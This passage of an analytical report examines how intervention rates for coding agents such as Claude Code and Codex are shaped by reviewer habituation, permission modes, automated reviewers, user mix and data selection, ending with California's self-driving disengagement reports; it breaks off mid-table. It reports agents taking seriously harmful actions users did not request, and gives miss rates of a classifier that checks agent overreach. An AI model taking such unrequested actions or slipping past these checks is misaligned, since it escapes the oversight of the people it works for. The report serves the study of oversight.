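Field data show that people's behaviour changes with experience, but the cause is harder to find. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes that somebody reviews before they go in) from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest.

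Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more without inspecting less, whereas the comments show declining effort. But reviewers usually comment in response to something in the code, so better code would attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. Fewer comments, like fewer interventions, could therefore reflect either better work by the agent or less attention from the reviewer.

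Yu and colleagues' other evidence is more useful. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approval of agents' work also correlated more strongly with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date. If updates to the agents had caused the rise in approval, the date should have mattered more. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule out real improvement.

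### When stepping in rarely is good supervision

Frequent intervention is not necessarily a sign of good supervision either. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Such a session would produce many interventions with little thought behind them.

An early intervention can also prevent later ones, so better supervision can lead to a lower intervention rate. Suppose a programmer reads the agent's plan and intervenes once, to reject a design choice that would have caused eight problems. A colleague who approves the same plan unread, then corrects six of the eight problems as they appear, has intervened six times and still has two problems left.

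Developers do much of their supervising at times that a count of interventions would miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that supervision begins when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify the results. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, while 2 others preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. These users were hardly complacent, since 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

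This reading also fits Anthropic's account of experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. A person who isn't answering a prompt every minute may have more attention for important decisions, and may answer one question about a plan better than fifty about individual commands.

Still, asking people less often doesn't guarantee that they will answer more carefully. In another group of Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the rules accounted for few of them.

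This result calls for caution because Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and because some participants may have welcomed the extra help and approved it deliberately rather than through inattention. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer prompts.

Familiarity with agents may not help much either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants with better Python skills fixed more silent defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a supervisor who rarely intervenes because she has used agents for a year isn't necessarily intervening at the right times.

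### Data that would separate the cases

Planted errors are the most direct test, because the researcher knows how many there are. A company could insert harmless mistakes into a small share of real sessions, with users' consent, and record the share of those mistakes that users correct. Then it could estimate the total number of real problems by dividing the number corrected by this catch rate. In the model's first case, the supervisor would catch 72% of planted errors, so the estimate would be 7.2 ÷ 0.72, or 10 problems. In the second, she would catch 24%, so it would be 7.2 ÷ 0.24, or 30. The method works only if planted errors are about as noticeable as real ones. The catch rate for obviously dangerous commands, for example, would be a poor estimate of the catch rate for silent defects.

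Later repairs provide a second check. If people have to undo or fix much of an agent's work in the following weeks, they evidently missed problems at the time. One of the model's two cases has eight times as many uncorrected problems as the other, so even a rough count of repairs should distinguish them, though the count would miss problems that nobody finds.

In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote. But when the agent wrote virtually all of it, the saved code introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, against 0.15 when person and agent wrote it together. Users also kept more of what the agent produced in the first case (65.0% against 55.9%), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better output or less scrutiny. The security findings point towards less scrutiny, but they come from an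 automated scanner, and users may have been writing different kinds of software in the two cases.

OpenAI could test the agent's unaided work on a random sample of tasks in which nobody intervenes. This would also measure how often problems occur without having to estimate how attentive supervisors are. Asking users why they intervened in ordinary sessions would provide the model's last term, the interventions not caused by a problem.

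The sample needs to be random because selected sessions can mislead. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is useful evidence that harm gets past human approval in real work, but it doesn't establish how often, or that harm was more common under manual approval. The same percentages could arise if serious harm were equally common in both modes. For example, 10 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode might contain serious harm, and the safety systems might flag all 10, along with 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 10 of 160 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 10 of 420 flagged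 auto mode sessions (2.4%).

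## How product design changes the rate

Manual approval and auto mode differ in who checks an action before it runs. A developer can therefore lower its published intervention rate by making auto mode the default, even if the model, the users and their tasks stay the same.

### A new default in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each file edit and shell command. Auto mode launched in March 2026 as an option on the Team plan, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default.

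In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual mode as the default for Enterprise plans, API keys, scripted runs and cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. A later edition makes auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

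The August default also required a recent version of Claude Code, so it took effect as people updated. The average rate across all users could therefore have fallen gradually over several weeks, as it would if they were slowly coming to trust the agent.

The new default also makes older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Anthropic's February study found that beginners interrupted less than experienced users, but many beginners now start in auto mode. If they interrupt more because they no longer have prompts to refuse, the gap will narrow even if no one's skill or trust has changed.

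### One session under both settings

Suppose a session in Manual mode brings up 40 approval prompts. The user allows 39, refuses one, and interrupts the agent twice. Now suppose she does the same work in auto mode, where the second model blocks the action she would have refused and she again interrupts twice.

| What the analyst counts | Manual approval | Automated checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
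| Every human contact | 42 | 2 | −95% |
| Refusals and interruptions | 3 | 2 | −33% |
| Interruptions only | 2 | 2 | None |

The developer could truthfully report any of these three changes. The first is so large because it includes the 39 approvals, which aren't interventions because they didn't change the work. Even the drop from 3 to 2 doesn't mean the agent needed less correction, because it attempted the same bad action both times and a machine stopped it the second time. The user may never learn of the attempt, because auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route.

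The second model won't always stop an action that the user would have stopped. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, whereas a user may refuse an action simply because she dislikes the agent's approach. Anthropic also lets edits inside the project folder skip the check, since users can review them later in the project's history, so the ferry agent's edit to the timetable would not have been checked.

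Interruptions may therefore rise once the prompts are gone. Suppose 100 sessions like the one above contain 100 refusals and 200 interruptions, and that 20 of the refused actions were dangerous and 80 merely unwanted. When Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, it missed 17%. At that rate, it would let through about 3 of the 20 dangerous actions. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, so nearly all of the 80 unwanted actions would probably go ahead too. If users noticed all 83 actions and pressed Escape each time, interruptions would rise from 200 to 283, but the total of refusals and interruptions would fall from 300 to 283. If users noticed none of them, interruptions would stay at 200 and the unwanted work would remain.

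Some of those actions would also finish before anyone could press Escape. The user would then complain or repair the damage, and a count of interruptions would include neither.

### Fewer questions from the agent

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If each question ends a turn, fewer questions mean fewer and longer turns. A session with 2 interruptions in 20 turns has a rate of 10%. If Claude skips five questions and nothing else changes, the session has 15 turns and the rate rises to about 13%.

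Other releases have changed how the agent handles questions without changing its permission mode. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, records that question dialogs no longer continue on their own by default, so the agent has to wait for a person to answer. This change would raise the number of human answers and the time agents spend waiting, even if the model stayed the same.

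### Rules, bypasses and sandboxes

Many users had removed most of their prompts before the default changed. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts and has no second model checking the actions. If the other 75% of sessions averaged 40 prompts each, the average over all sessions would be about 30. If half of all sessions started in bypass mode, the average would fall to about 20, even though the other sessions still averaged 40.

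Users can also write allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as one that allows anything run through Python. The share of users with at least one rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week, so prompts per session would probably have fallen that summer even without a new default or a new model.

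A product can show users fewer prompts without checking the agent less. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules, so the second model checks commands that those rules used to allow. If a user had allowed all Python commands, switching to auto mode could leave the number of prompts unchanged while more of the agent's commands were checked.

Another way to remove prompts is to use a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system limits the files an agent can change and the servers it can contact. Because these limits hold whatever the agent attempts, the product can let it run commands inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same reduction would leave about 6 of the 40 prompts in the invented session and lower total human contacts from 42 to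 about 8. The agent would be no more skilled, and the limits on files and servers would give it less freedom in some respects.

### Correcting the work earlier or later

Plan Mode lets users raise some objections earlier, before the agent edits anything. This can lower the number of rejections, because a session contains far more permission requests than plans. At Anthropic's rejection rates of 3% for requests and 39% for plans, 40 requests would lead to 1.2 rejections on average, and a single plan to 0.39. A product that replaced those requests with one plan would therefore record about two-thirds fewer rejections, even though users reject a plan 13 times as often as a request.

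A rejected plan counts as an intervention here because the agent has already been working on it. An analyst who starts counting at the agent's first edit would leave it out. Users can also open a plan in a text editor and change it before the agent proceeds, which alters the work without a rejection.

When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, she can choose to continue in auto mode. If she does, she will see few prompts for the rest of the session, so a low intervention count for that work partly reflects her earlier review of the plan.

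A count of interruptions leaves out typed messages that redirect the agent without stopping it, and these messages can also go missing from the records. Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a bug, fixed in April 2026, that affected messages users typed while viewing a running subagent. Claude Code hid these messages from the subagent's transcript and attributed them to the main agent. Anyone counting human corrections from those transcripts would have mistaken some of them for instructions from one agent to another.

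Running agents in parallel lowers the rate per session because one person has to divide her attention among them. Suppose a programmer interrupts twice in an hour when she runs one agent. If she runs four at once and still interrupts twice an hour, the rate falls from 2 per session to 0.5. Background agents also make it unclear what to count. Claude Code can now spread one request across tens or hundreds of agents, and an analyst has to decide whether stopping the job counts as one interruption or one per agent.

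When people review an agent's work after the run, their corrections can fall outside the session. Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code in auto mode, has agents work on research overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. If an engineer then rejects one, the overnight session still has no interventions. Anthropic also reports that, among adopters on Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers requested changes to the same share of pull requests as before, they would make about 25% more requests, but a count of interruptions would include none of them.

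### The ferry session in other products

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with different rules for when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its usual configuration edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. For folders without version control (a saved history of changes), Codex recommends a read-only setting, which requires approval for edits and commands.

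The table shows how the documented rules apply to the ferry session, assuming that the tests don't need the network and the programmer never changes the settings. She therefore sees one more prompt in Manual mode than in the original session. Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on a remote server, approves file edits in advance.

| Product and setting | Approval prompts | Interruptions |
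|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code on the web, Accept edits | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, usual configuration | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, read-only | 4 | 1 |

If approvals counted as human involvement, Codex would look far more autonomous than Claude Code in Manual mode when the company using it keeps its code under version control, and exactly as autonomous when it doesn't.

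Codex also has an Auto-review mode, in which a second agent decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them outright. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Requests to the user therefore fell 240-fold, from 7.2% to 0.03% of the same 10,000 actions. They caution that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and how the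 sandbox is set up.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate in that the agent can't reach more files or servers than before. But the user has given it more latitude, as this report uses the term, because it can now leave the sandbox without asking her.

Codex and Claude Code also record repeated denials differently. After three in a row, Codex aborts the turn with an interrupt, while Claude Code returns to manual approval prompts. A program that counted every interrupted turn as a human intervention would therefore count one in Codex, although nobody had intervened, and none in Claude Code unless the user then pressed Escape.

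### When design is part of autonomy

Arguably, none of this makes the rate misleading, because people use agents inside products, and an agent allowed to run its own tests gets further without a person than one that has to wait for permission. Anthropic takes the same view of autonomy in its February study.

The reply is right about autonomy exercised if the removed prompts were delaying the work. Suppose the ferry programmer gives the agent its task and leaves for a two-hour meeting. In Manual mode, the agent reads a few files, asks to run the tests and waits until she returns. In auto mode, it could repair the emails before she is back. The change of setting alone leads the agent to exercise much more autonomy in auto mode.

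If she had stayed at her desk and allowed each of 40 prompts within two seconds, they would have taken her at most 80 seconds. Auto mode would spare her those decisions, but the agent would do almost the same work in almost the same time. Human contacts in the invented session would still fall by 95%, which greatly overstates how much more the agent worked on its own.

The reply does not hold for capability, because removing a prompt gives the agent more permission without making it more capable. An agent that couldn't fix the booking site on 13 August would still fail under the new default on 14 August, though it might run for longer first.

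Other product changes can make the agent more capable, for example by giving it a browser or helping it keep track of a long job, and these may also reduce interventions. But a reader who sees only the lower rate can't tell whether the developer improved the agent or stopped it from asking the user.

### Separating the product from the model

Developers could start by reporting the rate separately for each permission mode. Suppose people intervene 3 times per session in Manual mode and 2 times in auto mode, and neither rate changes. If the share of sessions in auto mode rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average falls from 2.8 to 2.2. A chart of the average would show a 21% improvement, but separate charts for each mode would show no change.

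If an organisation turns on monitoring, Codex logs the approval policy at the start of each conversation and records whether the user or the configuration made each approval decision. But users change modes midway through conversations. In Claude Code, they can do so with a keystroke, by approving a plan, or by choosing an option on an approval prompt that allows the command and switches to auto mode. Analysts should therefore assign each turn or action to the mode in force at the time, rather than to the starting mode.

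Charts should also mark product changes, including small ones. Version 2.1.111 of Claude Code, released on 16 April 2026, added a new effort setting for Claude Opus 4.7. It also stopped some harmless read-only commands from triggering permission prompts and added a feature that searches a user's past sessions for commands to allow-list. Someone comparing permission prompts before and after that date could easily credit the model with a reduction that came from the permission rules.

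When a new model and a new product design arrive together, marking the date doesn't separate their effects. *Compare Versions*, another copy of the release notes, shows that the release introducing Claude Opus 4.8 also added an instruction for Claude to ask multiple-choice questions only about decisions it could not make itself. If Claude asked fewer questions afterwards, the cause could have been the model, the instruction or both. Running the older model with the new instruction would help to distinguish them.

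A developer could measure the effect of a default mode by assigning it at random to new users while keeping the model and software version the same. Some users will switch modes, so the analyst should compare users by the default they were assigned. Suppose 30% of sessions in the manual-default group and 90% in the auto-default group end up in auto mode, with averages of 2.4 and 1.8 interventions per session. The auto default then reduced interventions by an average of 0.6 per session. Dividing this by the 60-point difference in auto-mode use (0.6) gives an estimated average reduction of 1 intervention per session among sessions whose mode depended on the default. This last step assumes that the default affects interventions only through the mode people use.

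Anthropic's staggered rollout allows a weaker version of this test. Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode for some weeks after 14 August, so the company could compare the change in their intervention rate over those weeks with the change on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If a new model reached all these customers at once, subtracting one change from the other would remove much of its effect. The comparison would be less reliable than a randomised one because Enterprise customers may respond differently to a new model and could already turn on auto mode themselves.

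## How the mix of users and tasks changes the rate

An intervention rate can change even when the model, the product and its settings stay the same, because the rate is an average across the agent's users and the tasks they give it. This average depends on who adopts the agent, who stays long enough to count as experienced, which tasks people hand over, and which sessions the data include.

### A falling total from rising rates

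Suppose novices intervene in 5% of turns and experts in 9%, roughly the interruption rates in Anthropic's February study, and each group accounts for half of all turns. The overall rate is 7%. A few months later, the rates have risen to 5.5% for novices and 9.9% for experts, but novices now account for three-quarters of turns, so the overall rate has fallen to 6.6%.

| | Before | After | After, with the original shares |
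|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' rate | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Experts' rate | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Novices' share of turns | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Overall rate | 7.0% | 6.6% | 7.7% |

The overall rate fell from 7.0% to 6.6% although both groups intervened more. The last column removes the effect of the new mix by a method called direct standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates in younger and older populations. The analyst chooses a fixed set of shares, multiplies each group's rate by its fixed share, and adds the results:

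standardised rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

With the original shares, the rate would be 0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × 9.9% = 7.7%. The 0.4-point fall therefore combines a 0.7-point rise from people's behaviour and a 1.1-point fall from the change in mix.

The choice of shares matters when the groups' rates move in opposite directions. If the novices' rate had fallen from 5% to 4% while the experts' rose from 9% to 10%, the standardised rate would stay at 7.0% with equal shares, fall from 6.0% to 5.5% with 75% novices, and rise from 8.0% to 8.5% with 25% novices. No single figure is right in such a case, so the developer should publish the rate for each group.

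Reweighting also corrects only for shifts between the groups the analyst has defined. If the earlier novices were mostly programmers and the later ones mostly lawyers, any difference between programmers and lawyers will look like a change in how novices behave. Smaller groups reduce this problem, but some will then contain too few turns to give a reliable rate, and a group that didn't exist in the first period has no share from that period to use as a weight.

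### Who adopts the agent

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. If novices and experts had each made half of all turns before that, and the newcomers were all novices who used the agent as much as everyone else, novices' share of turns would have risen from 50% to 75%, as in the example. If novices had kept interrupting 5% of their turns and experts 9%, the overall interruption rate would have dropped from 7.0% to 6.0% within weeks.

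Rapid growth therefore probably lowered Claude Code's interruption rate. Its effect on a count that includes refused approvals is less clear, because beginners approved more actions by hand and so had more chances to refuse one.

Anthropic says a stable median turn length is to be expected while inexperienced people, who give the agent less latitude, keep joining. Established users could have been letting the agent work for longer each month without any visible change in the median.

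Newcomers may also differ from earlier users in occupation. In its June study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic inferred users' occupations from their sessions and found that management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing groups outside software. A lawyer who can't read code has fewer reasons to stop the agent midway, but she may need more attempts to explain what she wants. The study compares success rates across occupations but not intervention rates, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

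Independent data have the same problem. Between April and September 2026, the SWE-chat dataset of Baumann and colleagues grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Much of that rise could come from the change in projects and products, since at least 502 of the 707 repositories were new to the dataset, though agents may also have improved. A fairer comparison would use only the repositories in both releases.

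### Who stays long enough to count as experienced

Anthropic's February chart plots interruptions against the number of sessions a user has completed. Nearly everyone who signs up contributes data on early sessions to such a chart, but the data on later sessions comes only from people who keep using the product.

Imagine that 100 people sign up. Eighty of them always interrupt 4% of turns and 20 always interrupt 9%, for an average of 5%. If only the 20 stay, the average among experienced users will be 9%, although nobody has changed how they supervise the agent.

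Departures could also hide a change in behaviour. If the people who interrupt most are the most frustrated and leave first, those who stay started below 5% and increased their interruptions by more than the curve shows. Departures can therefore raise or lower the experienced users' rate.

In Anthropic's June study, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who often give up on a session may be more likely to stop using the product, so novices may leave at a higher rate. But these figures don't establish whether the people who left had interrupted more or less than others.

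Survival can produce a curve like Anthropic's only if people differ in lasting ways, and some evidence suggests they do. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions into types by the user's behaviour, then assigned each user the type that fitted most of their sessions. On average, that type matched 74.5% of a user's sessions. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because one type is common throughout the dataset: the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details while keeping to a stable goal.

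Timing also complicates the curve, because its experienced end contains more recent sessions, with newer models. A user who signed up in September could complete ten sessions within days but would need months to complete 750.

Readers can easily mistake this sort of comparison for evidence of learning, as a finding about Claude's chat product shows. In an Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that longer-standing users attempt more valuable tasks and get successful responses more often. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that people who have used Claude for at least six months have a 10% higher success rate, and quotes the view that this shows users can develop the relevant skills.

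But the conversations all date from 5 to 12 February 2026, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out. A one-week sample compares people who joined at different times, so it can't show anyone improving over six months. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country, but the people who stayed may still have been better at using Claude from the start. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report, lists this survivorship bias among the explanations Anthropic discusses, along with learning by doing and differences between early and late adopters.

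To separate the effect of learning from the effect of some users leaving, an analyst could take everyone who eventually completed 200 sessions and plot their interruption rate at their 10th, 50th and 200th sessions. In the invented example, the line would be flat at 9% for the 20 people who stayed. A rising line would mean those users had changed their behavior, although newer models might be part of the reason.

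Anthropic's June sample is poorly suited to this because it averages only 1.7 sessions per person. SWE-chat is more promising. Its 589 users average about 30 sessions each, and Baumann and colleagues report that 78% of them contributed more than one.

### Which tasks people hand over

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic's June study. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

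If sessions spent fixing code needed four interventions each and all other sessions needed two, this change would lower the average from 2.66 to 2.38, about 10%. If fixing sessions needed two and the others needed four, the average would rise from 3.34 to 3.62. The June study doesn't report interventions by kind of work, so it's unknown whether the change would raise or lower the average.

Intervention rates can differ greatly between tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on about 46% of prompts overall, but on 74% of those about the visual interface of websites and apps. Users also interrupted and pushed back more when they asked the agent to write or restructure code than when they asked it to explain or test code. The agent likewise asked questions more often when writing code (6.8% of turns) than when explaining and testing it (2.7%). If a product's users began asking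 more questions about existing code, its intervention rate would therefore probably fall, even with the same agent.

Reweighting by kind of work would remove only part of this effect, because the tasks within each kind also changed. Using freelance job postings as a guide to prices, Anthropic estimated that over the seven months the value of building tasks rose by about 43% and the value of fixing tasks by 32%. If more valuable tasks need more help, the reweighted rate would rise even if the agent had not become worse.

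Task difficulty can even appear to have the opposite of its real effect. Claude Code users interrupt more on complex tasks, but complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced people who supervise less. If hands-on users mostly bring easy tasks and hands-off users mostly bring hard ones, the overall intervention rate can be lower on hard tasks even when both groups intervene more on them.

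| | Hands-on users | Hands-off users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 4% of 90 turns | 1% of 10 turns | 3.7% |
| Hard tasks | 8% of 10 turns | 2% of 90 turns | 2.6% |

Each group intervenes twice as often on hard tasks as on easy ones, yet the overall rate is lower for hard tasks. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent needs less help with hard tasks.

Calculating the rate separately for each type of user keeps the mix of users from distorting it, but only if the analyst can classify users without using their interventions. The expertise ratings in Anthropic's June study don't meet this condition. Claude rated users partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Someone who often corrects the agent is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, so a table of corrections by expertise would show experts correcting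 more partly because of how the study defines expertise.

The number of sessions a user has completed avoids this circularity, but it measures experience with the agent rather than expertise in the task at hand, which is what the ratings cover. A senior engineer asking her first question about Rust, a programming language, is rated a beginner at Rust even if she has completed hundreds of sessions.

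How people divide the work with the agent can also change the rate. Anthropic found that Claude took about 8 actions per turn in sessions where the user made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. A shift towards letting Claude plan could therefore lower the intervention rate per action even if the rate per turn stayed the same.

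### Which sessions the data include

Figures from AI laboratories cover unusual users. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session comes from Anthropic's own staff, who can ask the agent's developers how best to use it. They may therefore give clearer instructions and intervene less than customers would. But experienced customers interrupt more often than beginners, and staff may resemble the experienced ones. The staff rate is thus a poor guide to the public's, which could be higher or lower. The change over time is more informative than the level, provided similar employees were doing similar work in both months.

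Some samples depend on how the work turned out. OpenAI's intervention figure covers only successful tasks, and SWE-chat misses sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculated that their mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100 would fall to 65.9 if one session in ten were a missing failure with a score of zero, and to 51.2 if three in ten were.

The missing sessions could also change the interruption rate. If they contained 10% of all turns, and users interrupted 20% of those, the true rate would be about 6% instead of the 4.5% in the dataset. If users usually walked away without stopping the agent, the true rate would be below 4.5%. The first case seems more likely, because the worst sessions in the dataset often ended with an interruption.

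*AgentLogs* (2026) includes sessions regardless of outcome, even runs that ended in an error and changes that nobody merged. It contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. But nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Cloud agents work remotely and return a pull request, so their users have less opportunity to stop them midway than a programmer watching Claude Code. A low interruption rate in this dataset would partly reflect that difference.

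Leaving out unattended work can raise the rate as agents become more autonomous. Anthropic's June study excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Suppose a team gives its agent 100 interactive jobs a week, of which 50 are routine and need no intervention and 50 need two each. The average is 1.0 interventions per job. If the team comes to trust the agent with routine work and schedules 40 of the routine jobs to run unattended, the remaining 60 interactive jobs still need 100 interventions. The published rate rises to about 1.7, even though the agent does more work on its own.

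The mix of products in a dataset can matter as much. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per turn in code-editor sessions and 0.051 in command-line sessions. The command-line sessions cluster in the later months of their data, so the overall rate would have fallen even if neither kind of session had improved.

This shift probably can't explain the whole decline, however. Tang and colleagues' trend line falls by 0.000264 breakdowns per turn each day, or about 0.12 over the 15 months it covers. Moving every session from the editor to the command line would lower the rate by only 0.081. The comparison is rough, because the averages and the trend line may weight sessions differently, but about a third of the decline seems to have another cause. Possible causes include better agents, different users or tasks, and developers noticing fewer problems.

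### Isolating a change in the agent

An analyst can keep the mix of users constant by comparing each user's intervention rate before and after a model release, so that new arrivals don't affect the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) applies the same principle to how long code lasts before someone modifies it. It compares agents' code only with human code in the same repository, then repeats the analysis across all repositories to see how much the answer differs. A developer could likewise publish the within-user change next to the change in the overall average, to show how much of a trend came from the mix of users.

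Even when a comparison follows the same users from an old model to a new one, their tasks may change. People often try harder jobs with a better model, which could raise their intervention rate even as the agent improves. They also gain experience over time. Users who keep the old model over the same weeks can help estimate the effect of experience, though people who switch early may differ from them in other ways.

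Measuring the rate on a fixed set of tasks keeps changes in the task mix from affecting it, much as a price index tracks the cost of the same goods from month to month. *Trace2Eval* (2026) builds such a set from real traffic. It starts with a random sample of 20,000 anonymised coding-agent logs from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concern code. It labels them by task type, setting, technical field and user role, then selects 129 tasks whose mix resembles the traffic. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, contains a much larger proportion of debugging than the traffic does.

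The selection also favours tasks that separate stronger agents from weaker ones, so the basket may match the subjects of real work better than its difficulty. The basket will become outdated as usage changes. One based on Claude Code's October 2025 sessions would have given fixing code a third of the weight, but by April 2026 fixing code made up less than a fifth of sessions.

A basket of tasks also needs a user who can intervene. SWE-Together, which Baumann and colleagues list among the benchmarks built on their data, turns recorded sessions into tasks with a simulated user. Running each new model with the same simulated user would show whether the agent needs less help when supervision stays constant. This is closer to a measure of capability than of the autonomy the agent exercises, because real users may supervise a new model differently.

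Randomly assigning models can balance both users and tasks in real use. Tang and colleagues similarly say they would need controlled deployments to fully separate their own trends from changes in models and products. The timing of the assignment determines what the experiment measures. If the company picks the model at random after a user types a request, both models receive the same mix of opening tasks, and the difference in interventions reflects how each model handles them. If it assigns each user one model for several months, the difference also includes any change in what people ask for and how closely they watch.

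The longer experiment has to account for users who leave. If the weaker model drives away the people who intervene most, its intervention rate will fall and it will look better than it is. The company should report how many users in each group stopped using the product, along with the rates.

Such an experiment would need roughly 63,000 turns per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7.0% and 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that turns are independent. In practice it would need more, because one person's turns resemble each other. A company with millions of users could collect this data quickly. It would also have to check the finished work in both groups, because fewer interventions don't always mean fewer mistakes.

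## Intervention rates as public statistics: lessons from self-driving cars

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to disclose a count much like the ones AI developers now volunteer. Every year, the companies told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how far their cars had driven themselves and how often the automated driving had switched off so that a human driver could take control, which the rules called a disengagement. The press used the reports to rank the companies, and the companies objected to the rankings. In April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that dropped the requirement.

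### What counted as a disengagement

California's testing rules, which took effect in September 2014, required companies to report detected failures of the technology and cases in which the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies did not have to report a driver switching to manual driving at the end of a shift. For each reported event, the company described the cause and the kind of road.

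The second situation requires a judgement that nobody can check afterwards. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, she will never learn whether it was about to brake by itself. Google, whose project became the robotaxi company Waymo, used simulations to estimate what would have happened. Its first filing, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. Drivers had taken over for safety in 69 of them, and Google estimated that the car would otherwise have made contact with something in 13 of those 69. The other 56 were precautions by that standard, but they still counted as disengagements.

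A company's disengagement rate can depend heavily on which disengagements it counts. Apple's filing for 2018 worked out at roughly one disengagement every 1.1 miles, one of the worst figures that year. Apple explained that its drivers had been taking over very cautiously, and that since July it had counted only "important" disengagements. It had recorded 28 of those in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may also have improved that year, but the change in definition must explain most of a difference that large.

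Even the California DMV has described the old reporting duty in two ways. The definition covered failures and takeovers needed for safety. The *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies with identical cars and drivers would have filed very different numbers if one had followed the definition and the other had followed the later description.

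### Rankings by miles per disengagement

Journalists usually divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. These were the leading three for 2019.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
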